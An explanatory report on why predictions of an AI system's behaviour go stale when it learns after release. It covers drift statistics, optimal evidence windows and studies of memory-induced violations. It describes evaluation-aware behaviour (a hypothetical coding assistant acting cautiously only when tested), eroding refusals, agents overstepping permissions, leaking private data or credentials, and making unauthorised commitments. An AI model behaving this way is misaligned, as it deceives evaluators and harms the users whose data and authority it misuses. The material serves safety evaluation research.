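# How long predictions of an AI system's behaviour stay valid when it keeps learning or meets new situations

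## What a behavioural prediction rests on and why it goes stale

A behavioural prediction is a statement of how often an AI system will do a specific thing, in given kinds of situation, over a given period. Developers make such predictions when they release a model, and government safety institutes make them when they report on one. A company also makes one, usually without writing it down, when it gives a system work that a person used to do. The evidence is nearly always past behaviour, mostly from tests and sometimes from use. A prediction goes stale when that evidence no longer describes the system or the situations it now meets.

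In an invented example, an office assistant answers routine email, books meetings and files documents, and it keeps notes from one day to the next on how the staff like things done. Before the office started using it, it made 20 mistakes on 2,000 test tasks, a rate of 1%. The natural prediction is that it will also get about 1% of next month's tasks wrong. That prediction holds only if the assistant behaves next month as it did in the tests and next month's tasks resemble the test tasks.

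### Train, freeze, test, release

Developers of large language models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, usually train a model on a huge body of text, train it further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and then stop. After that, the model's weights, the billions of numbers adjusted during training, stay fixed. Testers examine this saved copy, or snapshot, and the developer releases it. Fazl Barez, in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), describes the sequence as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy, and remarks that people overlook the freezing although much depends on it. Because the weights are frozen, testers can treat the system they examine and the system customers use as the same.

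The system has to stay the same across users as well as over time. Testers assume that a result from one copy in one week holds for every customer until the developer deliberately changes something. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, a May 2026 position paper by Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, calls this assumption temporal and user invariance. Monitors that watch a system in use depend on the same assumption, because developers tune them on the snapshot they tested. If the system then learns, a monitor may raise alarms over inputs the system now handles well, or miss kinds of failure that did not exist at release.

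Developers also benefit from doing safety training near the end, because no later training can undo it. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, a forum essay on language-model agents, calls this the last-mover advantage and argues that learning after release removes it.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the model, notes that figures published at an earlier model's launch describe the versions tested at that time, and that later versions may score differently. OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 says the company is "continually iterating" on its models, so one product name can cover several systems in a row. When the developer makes each change as a separate update, someone can test the new version before release. But if a model keeps changing, Stephanie Chan points out in her 2026 slides *What happens after we solve continual learning?*,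 nobody can assume that release tests still hold, and current test methods cost too much to run continually.

### The state of a system

Pacchiardi and colleagues describe all this with a small piece of notation. Call the input x and the output y. Call the system's state z, meaning everything inside the system that affects its next output: its context (the text of the current session), its stored memory, its weights and its settings. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same input can produce different answers. What the state and the input together determine is the spread of answers, written

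p(y | z, x)

and read as "the probability of output y, given state z and input x". Now number the exchanges between system and user. After exchange t the system may update its state from what came in, what it answered and what feedback r it received:

zₜ₊₁ = U(zₜ, xₜ, yₜ, rₜ)

where U stands for whatever learning mechanism the system has. A frozen system has none, so zₜ equals the release state z₀ at every t, and the spread of answers depends on x alone. Two people who put the same question to it in January and in June may read different answers, but both answers come from the same spread. That is why 2,000 test tasks are good evidence about a frozen assistant: they are draws from the distribution that the office will go on drawing from.

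Each user's copy of a learning system starts in state z₀ and then diverges from the others. Suppose the sales and accounts departments of the example office each have a copy of the assistant. After a month of different work and corrections, the two copies are in different states, and the test report describes neither state exactly.

Settings belong in z because the software around the model affects its output. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports OpenAI's estimate that most evaluations carry noise of a few percentage points, depending on the saved copy of the weights, the surrounding software and the particular run. Noise of that size matters a great deal for a mistake rate of 1%, though it may not for a benchmark score of 80%.

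No one can compare two states of a system by reading billions of numbers. Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore summarise the system in a behavioural profile, much as psychology describes people by fairly stable traits instead of by their genes and their whole past. The profile covers capabilities and propensities. Capabilities are what the system can do, from general ones such as planning many steps ahead to specialised ones such as helping with chemical synthesis. Propensities are what it tends to do under given conditions, such as how readily it refuses, how honest it is and how it makes decisions. A count of the office assistant's mistakes mixes capabilities, such as whether it can reconcile five calendars, with propensities, such as whether it asks before it writes to someone outside the firm.

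Pacchiardi and colleagues leave some things that matter out of a profile, including single facts (such as a customer's billing record) and affordances (their word for the tools and permissions a system has). If the office lets the assistant approve invoices, its traits stay the same but it can make new kinds of mistakes. They also accept that no profile predicts behaviour completely, partly because nobody knows exactly which traits to measure and partly because the outputs are random. They want evaluators to test a profile's trajectory, meaning how it changes as the system learns, instead of a single snapshot.

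### Three levels of continual learning

Continual learning means that a system's behaviour changes automatically after release in response to what it experiences. Pacchiardi and colleagues distinguish three levels, according to which part of the system's state changes.

In-context learning lasts for one conversation. If a user tells ChatGPT at the start that a client is Swiss, the user can expect prices in francs for the rest of the conversation, but has to repeat the information in a new one unless it was saved.

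Memory-based learning keeps what the system has learned in an external store that later sessions can access. ChatGPT's memory is a familiar example. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, it learns a user's preferences, projects and constraints so that conversations need not start from scratch. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* lists past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files, and content from connected apps such as Gmail as sources it may draw on. Through connected apps, text that other people wrote can enter the system's state.

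Weight-based learning alters the model's parameters. The closest everyday example is the router that came with GPT-5 in ChatGPT, which decides which model should answer each message. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes the router as continuously trained on real signals, including when users switch models and which responses they prefer. The example is imperfect because OpenAI did not specify there whether new router weights went live automatically or only after someone had approved them. For the large models themselves, this kind of learning is mostly at the research stage, as with the scheduled "sleep" phase from Google Research that Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* describes.

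A system can learn at more than one level at once. The office assistant learns within a session and through its notes, while its weights stay fixed. A new version from the developer also changes z, but it does not count as continual learning because somebody decided on it. Extra computation on a hard question does not count either. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates such computation from continual learning by whether the change persists. A longer search may improve one answer but usually leaves the system as it was.

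Some researchers use the term "continual learning" more narrowly. Barez says that memory and document retrieval do not count because they do not change the weights, although he also co-wrote the paper by Pacchiardi and colleagues, which counts both. *Angles of attack for continual learning safety*, a 2026 post from the research group Aether, opens with the claim that continual learning largely does not exist yet in language models, and Chan classes in-context learning and text-based memory as "hacks". Hou and colleagues trace the narrow usage to the field's history. Classical research assumed that learning happens in a training stage before deployment, that its results are stored in the parameters, and that it works by gradient updates, which are small corrections to the weights that reduce error. Hou and colleagues now treat when a system learns, where it stores the result and how the update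 works as open questions.

The broad usage is better for predicting behaviour, because the distribution p(y | z, x) shifts whichever part of z has changed. A misleading note can disrupt a month of filing as much as a bad weight update. Barez's distinction matters for repair, because an administrator can delete a harmful document from a store, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from the weights.

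### Change in the system and change in the situations

The assistant's overall mistake rate is an average over the kinds of task it receives:

mistake rate = Σₖ wₖ · eₖ(z)

Here wₖ is the share of tasks of kind k, and eₖ(z) is the chance that the system, in state z, makes a mistake on such a task. Learning changes the error rates eₖ, and a change in the office's work changes the shares wₖ. Suppose 1,800 of the 2,000 test tasks were routine and produced 9 mistakes, while the other 200 involved meetings across time zones and produced 11.

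| Invented case | Share of time-zone tasks | Mistakes, routine | Mistakes, time-zone | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As tested | 10% | 0.5% | 5.5% | 1.0% |
| Only the situations change | 40% | 0.5% | 5.5% | 2.5% |
| Only the system changes | 10% | 2.0% | 5.5% | 2.35% |
| Both change | 40% | 0.5% | 1.75% | 1.0% |

In the second row, the firm has opened a branch in Singapore. The assistant does exactly what it did in the tests, but its mistake rate is two and a half times what the office expected. The same would happen with a completely frozen system. In the third row, the work is unchanged, but the assistant has saved a wrong note about where invoices go and now misfiles some of them.

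In the last row, the Singapore branch has opened and the assistant has learned which colleague sits in which time zone, and the effects of the two changes cancel out. The 1% prediction is still correct, but it is stale, meaning that it has lost its support. The tests behind it covered neither the present assistant nor its present work, and the office has no reason to expect the two effects to keep cancelling out.

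In practice, an AI system can change while its situation stays the same, or the reverse. In May 2025, OpenAI explained how it had rolled back a newly released version of GPT-4o because of sycophancy, or being too eager to please, and had changed the standing instructions of the version that stayed in use. The cause was in the system, regardless of what users were asking. Barez gives an example of the opposite case, in which a coding model that finished training in January knows nothing about programming libraries released in March. Similarly, in an example from Chan, a self-driving car that never changes will start breaking the law on the day traffic law changes.

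Once a system is in use, changes in the system and changes in its inputs tend to cause each other. Pacchiardi and colleagues point out that a system's outputs help determine its next inputs, either because people react to them or because the system chooses which tool to call or page to open. For example, staff who notice that the assistant has become good at travel bookings will send it more of them.

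A real product close to the office assistant shows how hard it can be to tell the two apart. In September 2026 OpenAI launched "dots", always-on agents that handle recurring work across email, text messages and Slack. In one evaluation, each agent worked through a first task, five or ten related tasks and a final task in one persistent environment, and its permissions often changed along the way without anyone saying so explicitly. OpenAI flagged 8.6% of samples for moderate overstepping, such as carrying information between unrelated jobs, when there were five tasks in between, and 19.7% when there were ten. It saw no severe breaches. Some of the rise may simply reflect the number of tasks. If overstepping is equally likely at every task and a flag can fall anywhere in the chain, going from seven tasks to twelve would raise the rate from 8.6% to about 14%. The rest, if it is more than chance,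 could come from what the agent carried over or from the larger set of permissions it had to keep apart.

### Barez's coding assistant

Barez gives a longer example, a coding assistant he calls CodeBot. Testers examine it before release and accurately report that it refuses to write malware, gives only limited help with known vulnerabilities, and writes secure code by default. After release, CodeBot's weights update whenever users accept, reject or correct a suggestion. Barez imagines how six months of these updates could change its behaviour.

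Some of CodeBot's users are security researchers who discuss vulnerabilities for good reasons. CodeBot learns more about exploiting software from them, though nobody set out to teach it that. The report's capability finding is therefore out of date.

CodeBot's refusals also weaken if its updates follow user satisfaction. When it declines a request, some users reply that they are security professionals who need the code for authorised testing, and many of them are telling the truth. CodeBot learns that people who push back are usually legitimate, so it gives in more often. An assistant that learned only from whether its code ran correctly would not drift in this way.

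CodeBot may also learn to recognise tests. Evaluations tend to involve formal wording and systematic probing, and a system that has learned this association can behave more cautiously during them than in ordinary use. Retesting would reveal capability drift and eroding refusals, but it would not reveal this problem, because CodeBot would behave cautiously in the new test too. Testing more often might even make the problem worse, since, as both Barez and Chan warn, a system that learns from everything it meets also learns from its evaluations. Switching learning off during tests prevents this, but a system that has already learned to recognise tests can still do so.

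CodeBot is a thought experiment and includes no rates. In January 2026, Barez thought continual learning at scale was still some way off for the most advanced models. Test recognition is the least hypothetical part of his story because it does not depend on learning after release, and OpenAI lists evaluation awareness among the limits on what its alignment results for GPT-6 Astra can establish. Testers can at least look for this problem once before releasing a frozen model, but a model that keeps learning can develop it after they have looked.

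## Stating a prediction and calculating how fast its evidence ages

The office in the invented example expects its assistant to get about 1% of next month's tasks wrong. Few outcomes would show that expectation to be false. If the error rate turns out to be 1.6%, managers could disagree over whether that is "about 1%", and over whether a meeting booked in the wrong room counts as a mistake.

### Writing a prediction that can fail

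A checkable prediction fixes five things before the results come in: the behaviour, the kinds of situation, the state of the system, the period and the error allowed. The office might write this (all numbers for the office here and below are invented):

> Starting from the tested snapshot, with note-keeping switched on, the assistant will make between 4 and 18 mistakes in its next 1,000 tasks. About 100 of those tasks will involve time zones. A mistake is a wrong recipient, time or folder.

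A person or a program must be able to score the behaviour the same way every time. *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026) describes models trained to forecast how a reasoning model will behave, such as how consistent its answers will be if someone runs it again. It concludes that any behaviour a program can label automatically is a candidate for this kind of forecasting. The office manager can label mistakes by hand, but that takes more work, and a second manager might label them differently.

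Naming the state makes clear which system the prediction is about. If the developer replaces the underlying model in the third week, the prediction is void because that system is no longer in use. The office should list in advance the changes that would void the prediction. Otherwise somebody can excuse any failure by pointing to a change that happened in the meantime.

For a system that learns from its work, it is usually better to state how long a prediction holds in tasks than in calendar months, because the system has more chances to learn something wrong in a busy month than in a quiet one.

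### From a test record to a rate

The assistant made 20 mistakes in 2,000 test tasks, so the estimated rate p is 1%. The standard error, which measures how far chance alone typically moves such an estimate, is

√(p(1−p)/n) = √(0.01 × 0.99 / 2,000) ≈ 0.22 percentage points

About twice that on either side gives a 95% interval of 0.56% to 1.44%. Exact methods, which allow for the lopsided variation in small counts, give about 0.6% to 1.5%. If someone repeated the whole test many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

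The range of 4 to 18 mistakes in the next 1,000 tasks is proportionally wider because it allows for both uncertainty about the rate and chance variation in the next batch. It should cover about 95% of outcomes if nothing changes. But it is wide enough that if the assistant's true rate doubled to 2%, the count would still fall inside it nearly four times in ten.

Separate rates for each kind of task are less precise, but they still apply when the mix of tasks changes. The test rate is 5.5% for time-zone tasks, with an interval of about 3% to 10%, and 0.5% for routine tasks, with an interval of about 0.2% to 1%. The office would therefore predict a rate of 2.5% once the Singapore branch opens, with a margin of about 1.3 points either way.

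A different calculation is necessary when the tests turn up no failures at all. Suppose the office runs 3,000 further tasks to see whether the assistant ever sends payroll data outside the firm, and it never does. If the true chance per task is p, the probability of a clean record is (1−p)ⁿ. The largest p that would still produce a clean record 5% of the time solves

(1−p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

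because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. For 3,000 tasks the upper bound is 0.1%. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who had not yet seen a disastrous complication in some procedure, for series of more than 30 patients. Cook (2010), in *Estimating the chances of something that hasn’t happened yet*, applies it to proofreading: 20 pages without a typo suggest that fewer than 15% of pages have one, and 200 clean pages bring the figure down to 1.5%.

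Adding these bounds together gives an overly pessimistic total. If the office watches for ten kinds of severe act and sees none of them in 3,000 tasks, adding ten bounds of 0.1% gives 1%, while counting all ten kinds as a single event gives 0.1% from the same evidence. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* objects that the pessimism compounds when people combine such figures, and proposes another formula. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends starting from what people already know about the rate and carrying the full range of uncertainty into the decision. The rule of three is therefore best used for a single statement about a single event.

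The interval and the rule of three both assume that every task has the same fixed chance of a mistake, independent of the other tasks. In a system with memory, mistakes are often not independent. One wrong note about where invoices go can cause five filing mistakes in a row. If mistakes in use typically came in groups of five, 20 mistakes would be more like four separate events, and the interval around 1% would widen to run from almost zero to about 2%. The chance of a mistake also stops being fixed whenever the system learns or its work changes.

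### When the rate moves

Suppose instead that the true rate can move by up to d with each task, in either direction. The office estimates today's rate by averaging its last n tasks, a stretch of record known as a window. Two errors now pull against each other. The sampling error is about √(p(1−p)/n), as before, and shrinks as the window grows. The lag error arises because older tasks reflect an older rate. A task done j tasks ago may reflect a rate that differs from today's by as much as j × d, and averaged over the whole window the difference comes to about nd/2. The total is at most roughly

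E(n) = s/√n + nd/2, where s = √(p(1−p))

The best window is the one at which a slightly longer record would add as much lag as it removed in sampling error. Setting the slope of E(n) to zero gives

−s/(2n^(3/2)) + d/2 = 0, so n* = (s/d)^(2/3)

At that window the sampling error is exactly twice the lag error, and the total is

E* = (3/2) · s^(2/3) · d^(1/3)

The smallest achievable error therefore grows as the cube root of the drift rate. Halving this error would require the drift to slow to one-eighth of its current rate. Keeping more records would not halve it.

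With a mistake rate of 1% and drift of 0.1 percentage points per 1,000 tasks, s is 0.0995 and d is 0.000001. The best window is about 2,150 tasks, and the error is about 0.3 percentage points.

| Invented case: window, in tasks | Sampling error, points | Lag error, points | Total, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.44 | 0.03 | 0.47 |
| 1,000 | 0.31 | 0.05 | 0.36 |
| 2,150 | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.32 |
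| 5,000 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.39 |
| 10,000 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.60 |

The last 500 tasks are a better guide to today's rate than the last 10,000, so older data can make a prediction worse. If the drift is eight times faster, the best window shrinks to a quarter of its size, about 540 tasks, and the error doubles to about 0.64 points. A frozen system doing unchanging work has no drift (d = 0), so the best window includes every past task.

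The exact figures depend on how one adds up the errors. Using about two standard errors of sampling instead of one, for 95% confidence, lengthens the best window to about 3,400 tasks and raises the error to half a point, but doesn't change the cube-root relationship.

The formula describes today's rate, so a prediction about the next 1,000 tasks also has to allow for drift during those tasks. That drift adds at most 0.05 points on average and doesn't change the best window. The formula also counts only checked tasks. If staff check one task in ten, the rate can move ten times as far between checked tasks, and the best window is then about 460 checked tasks, with an error of about 0.7 points.

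Third, the original testers examined one snapshot with learning switched off, so all 2,000 results describe the same state, and the lag is the number of tasks since then multiplied by d. After 4,400 tasks in use, the rate may have moved by 0.44 points, which equals the margin on either side of the original estimate. An interval that allows for this movement would be twice as wide as the one in the test report.

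Lanzillotta, Samiei and colleagues (2026), in *To Retain or to Adapt?*, found a similar trade-off in systems that learn. They compared a learner that trains on all past tasks with one that starts afresh at each new task. Training on the whole past, they argue, assumes that future tasks will come from the same distribution as past ones. That is reasonable for a learner gradually exploring a large but stable world, but not when the world changes irreversibly. Neither learner was best in every setting, and under controlled drift a learner with a limited window beat both. A window of recent tasks works only where those tasks are also the most similar to the ones coming next. If the accounts department's work changes at the end of each quarter and then changes back, the previous quarter-end may be better evidence about the next one than last week is.

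### Theorems on drifting distributions

Learning theorists have found the same cube root in a harder problem, where a learner has to choose a rule, such as a spam filter, from a set of candidates while the data keep changing. They have proved that no method can avoid the cube root in general. *Learning with a Slowly Changing Distribution* (Bartlett, 1992) gives an upper bound on the error when the distribution of examples changes slowly but continually. The bound falls at first as examples accumulate, then settles at a level that grows with the square root of the rate of change.

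The cube root appears when no candidate rule fits the data perfectly. Let v be the VC dimension, a standard measure of how rich the set of candidate rules is, and let d now be the largest change in the distribution from one example to the next. Barve and Long (1996), in *On the Complexity of Learning from Drifting Distributions*, showed that the most drift a learner can tolerate while keeping its error within ε of the best candidate's is about ε³/v per example, apart from a logarithmic factor. Long (1999), in *The Complexity of Learning According to Two Models of a Drifting Environment*, removed that factor. Solving for ε gives an excess error of order (v·d)^(1/3).

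Ma, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Efficiently Learning Drifting Halfspaces with Massart Noise*, restate both results and examine a case between them, where labels are wrong at random but at no more than a known rate. A square root is possible in principle in that case, but they give evidence that, for linear classifiers, any algorithm fast enough to be practical is limited to the cube root.

The size of d depends on how one measures change. The early theorems counted every difference between two distributions, including differences that had no effect on mistakes. In *New Analysis and Algorithm for Learning with Drifting Distributions*, Mohri and Muñoz Medina (2012) replaced that measure with the discrepancy, the largest change in expected error for any candidate rule. In one of their examples, the two distributions are almost as far apart as the older measure allows, yet the discrepancy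 is zero. The office has only one candidate rule, the assistant, so its discrepancy is the change in the assistant's mistake rate. If customers start writing longer emails and the assistant handles them equally well, d is zero.

Mohri and Muñoz Medina also derived the best window for a learner that trains only on its most recent examples. Its length scales as d^(−2/3), as in the office's formula. They warn readers not to expect bounds under drift to shrink to zero as data accumulate.

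Choosing a window this way requires knowing d, which is usually unknown. Mazzetto and Upfal (2023), in *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift*, give an algorithm that works without it. The algorithm starts with the newest example and repeatedly compares the newest r examples with the newest 2r. If the difference is small enough to be due to chance, it doubles the window and compares again. Otherwise, it stops and keeps the shorter window. The resulting error is within a constant factor of what the best possible window would give, and they prove that no algorithm can do essentially better in the worst case. Because the algorithm doesn't assume a rate of drift, it can also keep useful evidence that a learner planning for steady drift would discard when the data fluctuate without a lasting change.

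*Model Assessment and Selection under Temporal Distribution Shift* (Han, Huang and Wang, 2024) addresses the problem closest to the office's, estimating the current error rate of one given model. Under bounded drift, its method achieves the same d^(−2/3) window and d^(1/3) error, again without knowing d. The method compares each window with all the shorter ones inside it and estimates random error from how much the results actually vary. Among later refinements, *An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions* (2024) covers shares across categories, such as the office's mix of tasks, and *Adaptive Estimation and Learning under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2025) reaches optimal error rates without keeping an explicit window.

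For rare mistakes, though, the guarantees' margins are too wide to use as they stand. With 95% confidence and a record of 4,000 tasks, Mazzetto and Upfal's rule would stop at 2,000 only if the rates in the two windows differed by more than 30 percentage points. They acknowledge that their allowance for chance can be loose because it ignores the particular distribution. Han and colleagues' method accounts for the low rate, but if the office groups its tasks into four batches of 1,000, it would still need a difference of about 2.5 points. Neither method would detect a rise in the assistant's mistake rate from 0.4% to 1.2%.

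An office can still use the doubling idea with an ordinary threshold of two standard errors, though it gives up the formal guarantee. Suppose the newest 1,000 tasks contain 15 mistakes and the 1,000 before them contain 9. Chance typically produces a gap of about 5, so the gap of 6 is below the threshold and the office doubles the window. The newest 2,000 tasks then contain 24 mistakes and the 2,000 before them contain 8. That gap of 16 is nearly three times what chance typically produces, so the office stops at 2,000 and estimates a mistake rate of 1.2%, compared with 0.8% from the full record.

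### Jumps, rare severe acts and unmeasured drift

The formula for the best window assumes that no single task can move the rate by more than d. A new model version, a changed permission or one badly wrong note can move it by a percentage point or more at once. Suppose the rate jumps from 1% to 3%. A hundred tasks later, a window of 2,150 tasks is still almost all old results, so it underestimates the rate by about 1.9 points. Using only the hundred new tasks avoids this bias but leaves a standard error of 1.7 points. Han and colleagues show that their method does about as well after a jump as someone who knew when it happened and discarded everything earlier, but that person would also have only a hundred tasks to go on. When the office knows the date of a change, it should start a new record from that date and run new tests instead of waiting for mistakes to accumulate.

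Rare severe acts need their own calculation, because a clean record contains no mistakes to average. The rule of three bounds the average rate over the last n tasks at 3/n. If the rate can drift by up to d per task, today's rate may be higher than that average by up to nd/2. The sum is smallest at n = √(6/d), where the bound equals √(6d). It grows with the square root of the drift, as in the theorems for data that some rule fits perfectly. Suppose the office wants to show that the assistant leaks payroll data in fewer than one task in 10,000. With a fixed rate, 30,000 clean tasks would be enough. If the rate can drift, the office needs 60,000, and the rate must move by less than about 0.00017 percentage points per 1,000 tasks. Counting leaks is not a practical way to measure drift that slow. Even a valid bound limits only the frequency of an act, not the harm a single one would do. Kinds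 of case that never came up in testing need different methods.

Ordinary drift is hard to measure too. The office could compare two successive blocks of tasks and look for a difference of two standard errors, but each block would have to be about twice the length of the best window. In the example, the office would need some 8,600 tasks, and by then the rate would have moved by almost 0.9 points. Drift fast enough to make a long record unreliable can therefore go undetected in that record for a long time, and alarms for change are subject to the same limit. The adaptive methods don't require an estimate of d, but they guarantee only that the error will be close to that of the best window, without showing how large that error is.

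An office that has to guess d will make a slightly smaller error by guessing too high than too low. If it assumes drift is eight times faster than it really is, it uses about 540 tasks and its error rises from 0.32 to 0.46 points. If it assumes drift is eight times slower, it uses about 8,600 tasks and the error rises to 0.54 points. Guessing too low is also harder to notice, because the standard error calculated from 8,600 tasks is only 0.11 points. A report that gives only that figure will look more precise than one based on the right window.

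## Measuring how stored memory changes behaviour

An office can measure how notes change its assistant's behaviour by testing the assistant with saved copies of them, which reveals drift much sooner than waiting for mistakes to accumulate. Suppose the office saves the notes at release, after one month and after three months. It runs the same test inputs, known as a probe set, with each copy and with no notes at all, keeping note-keeping switched off during the tests. Because the inputs and the model stay the same, any difference beyond chance comes from the notes.

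### Why a rising count of mistakes can mislead

Plotting mistakes against time, without using the saved copies, may not show whether memory caused them, because the agent's situation can change over the same period. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) tracked an email agent's violations over time, using one person's mailbox at Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. The 1,867 emails ran from January 2000 to August 2001. As the collapse approached, their volume surged and their topics became more sensitive. Violations by the agent with memory mounted up, such as leaks of private information and commitments it had no authority to make. They also mounted up for an agent without memory, so the trend over time could not show that memory was to blame.

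The plot used running totals, which can only go up, so the useful comparison is how steeply each total climbs. In the mailboxes tested, the total for the agent without memory stayed below the totals for agents with memory. But even a widening gap would not prove that a longer memory is more dangerous, because memory of any length may do more harm when the emails are sensitive. The example office would have the same trouble telling the two causes apart if its assistant's notes grew in the months when the Singapore branch opened.

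### Running the same probes against saved memories

Al-Tawaha and colleagues separate the two causes with a procedure that comes down to five steps:

1. Reset the agent and replay the first n interactions, so that it builds its memory from them alone.
2. Freeze that memory, so that the agent can read it but cannot add to it.
3. Give the agent a fixed set of harmless requests. They used 40 at each checkpoint, with checkpoints 200 interactions apart.
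4. Give the same model the same requests, with the same settings but no memory.
5. Count a violation as memory-induced only if the answer with memory is unsafe, the answer without memory is safe, and the unsafe content matches something the agent retrieved from its memory.

The result for each n is the rate at which probes lead to a memory-induced violation. With 40 probes, one extra violation raises the rate by 2.5 percentage points, and a rate of 30% has a standard error of about 7 points.

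Comparing answers probe by probe is more precise than comparing two totals. Suppose the office runs 400 difficult probes (all numbers invented), and the assistant gets 10 wrong without its notes and 19 wrong with them. If the office treats these as two separate rates, 2.5% and 4.75%, they differ by about 1.7 standard errors, which could easily be chance. But suppose 12 probes went from right to wrong and 3 went from wrong to right. The net change is 9 and its standard error is about √(12 + 3), or 3.9, so the change is about 2.3 standard errors.

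Step 5 would count only the 12 probes on which the notes did harm, not the 3 on which they helped. That count measures how often memory does harm, but the office needs the net change to update its prediction of the overall mistake rate.

### Violations as memory grows

Al-Tawaha and colleagues ran the procedure on two synthetic streams of about 4,000 messages each, one for a medical practice and one for a university registrar, and on Enron mailboxes. They compared eight memory designs, and the rate rose with memory size for most of them. On the synthetic streams, it reached about 30–50% for designs that keep a long history and search widely through it. The rate stayed roughly flat, often between 10% and 20%, for a short-term memory that returns only the latest items. Rates on the Enron mailboxes were lower, at about 5–15%, but the designs ranked in the same order.

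In one example, harmless memory entries combined into a harmful answer. A memory system had read two emails about severance pay, £15,000 for one employee and £25,000 for another, and summarised them as a range for European staff. When a third employee asked what to expect, the agent promised £20,000, a figure that appeared in neither email. In another example, the agent used an old postcode from its memory although the current email contained the correction.

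To test whether message order mattered, they kept the number of messages fixed and shuffled them, first in blocks of 50 and then one by one. The upward trend remained after both shuffles. One design, MemTree, did much better after the full shuffle, probably because it stores each new memory in a tree whose shape depends on the memories before it. But with most designs, two copies of an assistant that have done the same work in a different order should carry similar risks.

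The rates need more caution than the trend. Memory-induced violations are less common on randomly chosen requests, so Al-Tawaha and colleagues also built a harder probe set from harmless requests on which at least one memory design had failed in a pilot run. They warn against treating rates on these probes as deployment rates. The random probes showed the same upward trend at lower levels. To estimate a deployment rate from the hard probes, a tester has to know how common such cases are in deployment. Again using invented numbers, if 2% of the example office's tasks resembled its hard probes and notes caused a mistake on 40% of those, the notes would add 0.8 percentage points to the overall mistake rate.

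The published rates are also too high because the language model used as a judge flagged too many violations. A human check of 855 pairs of answers confirmed only 81 of the 161 violations that the judge had attributed to memory, though it found none that the judge had missed. Al-Tawaha and colleagues argue that such errors raise the whole curve equally and so cannot create a trend. That seems right for the most common error, in which the judge flagged routine office procedure. It is less certain where the judge misclassified a person's own data as a leak about somebody else, because a longer memory holds more of each person's data. Measuring the judge's error rate separately for short and long memories would show whether these errors contribute to the trend.

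A memory-induced violation can happen only after the agent retrieves something harmful, so a monitor can check the retrieved items before the agent writes its answer. Al-Tawaha and colleagues built a monitor that reads the request and the retrieved items, checks whether they concern the same people and subjects, and considers the items' age. It caught 97% of violations on the medical data and 98% on the registrar data. Judging from the combined accuracy scores they report, only about half of its alarms on the medical data were correct, and about 40% on the registrar data. These figures also depend on the judge's labels being correct.

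A separate test examined tool-using agents on OpenClaw and SecLaw, two platforms that give an agent access to the user's files, command line and credentials. The testers planted unique strings in the credential files and recorded a violation whenever one appeared in the agent's answer, in a file it wrote or in the log of its tool calls, so the test needed no judge. Each of the 20 probes involved a workflow note that the agent had saved earlier. The testers then filled the rest of the memory with up to 20,000 tokens (word fragments) of ordinary conversation between developers.

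Violations increased with memory length in all seven combinations of model and platform, most steeply for Claude Haiku 4.5 and least steeply for Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5.4 levelled off at 10% on OpenClaw but reached 30% on SecLaw (2 and 6 violations in 20 probes). The added conversation was unrelated to the probes, so it may have increased violations just by making the input longer.

### Unsafe habits from harmless tasks

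Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, include a control for length. Their agents kept short notes on how they had completed past tasks and looked up the three most relevant at each step. The past tasks were all harmless, such as finding things on websites or doing chores in a simulated house. Unlike agents that train themselves, these kept the same weights. The experimenters then gave the agents harmful tasks and measured the attack success rate, the share of these tasks on which an agent behaved unsafely.

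| Attack success rate, % | Browser tasks, without notes | Browser tasks, with notes | Household tasks, without notes | Household tasks, with notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37 | 50 | 21.2 | 29.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17 | 23 | 30.1 | 39.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48 | 61 | 24.5 | 36.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39 | 53 | 25.3 | 28.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 62 | 76 | 20.1 | 27.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 62 | 73 | 20.4 | 29.0 |
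| Qwen3-8B | 65 | 77 | 15.6 | 21.2 |

The browser tasks come from BrowserART, which has only 100 tasks, so the rise for Claude Sonnet 4.5 amounts to six tasks and could be chance. The overall pattern is more convincing than any single row, because the rate rose for all seven models on both sets of tasks. It also rose by 2 to 7 points on a third benchmark, Agent-SafetyBench.

To control for length, Zhao and colleagues removed the notes and padded the agent's standing instructions until the input was as long as before. In this experiment, where agents added to their notes as they worked, GPT-4o's rate on browser tasks was 37% at the start, 51% with notes and 38% with padding. Padding changed the browser rate by no more than 3 percentage points in any of the five models tested this way. On household tasks, two models were slightly safer with padding than at the start. So the content of the notes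 caused most of the increase, at least in this experiment. But the padding elaborated the agent's own instructions, so the result does not show that unrelated notes, like those in the OpenClaw test, are harmless.

Three annotators then examined cases in which notes had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. In most cases, the notes contained ordinary advice on getting things done. One agent had notes about activating key components, finding objects and breaking a task into steps. When the experimenters asked it to turn on a candle and put it in a cabinet, it drew up a plan to do so, citing all three notes, none of which covered when to stop. Agents became even less safe when they retrieved more notes at a time.

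In other cases, the notes mainly fixed formatting errors that had kept the agent from finishing the task. These made up 39% of the cases for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the household tests, but only 5% for GPT-4o in the browser tests. Such an agent has become more able to carry out a harmful request, but not more willing, and a tester can't tell the two apart from a rise in attack success alone. A tester updating a behavioural profile has to read the earlier failures and check whether the agent refused or got stuck.

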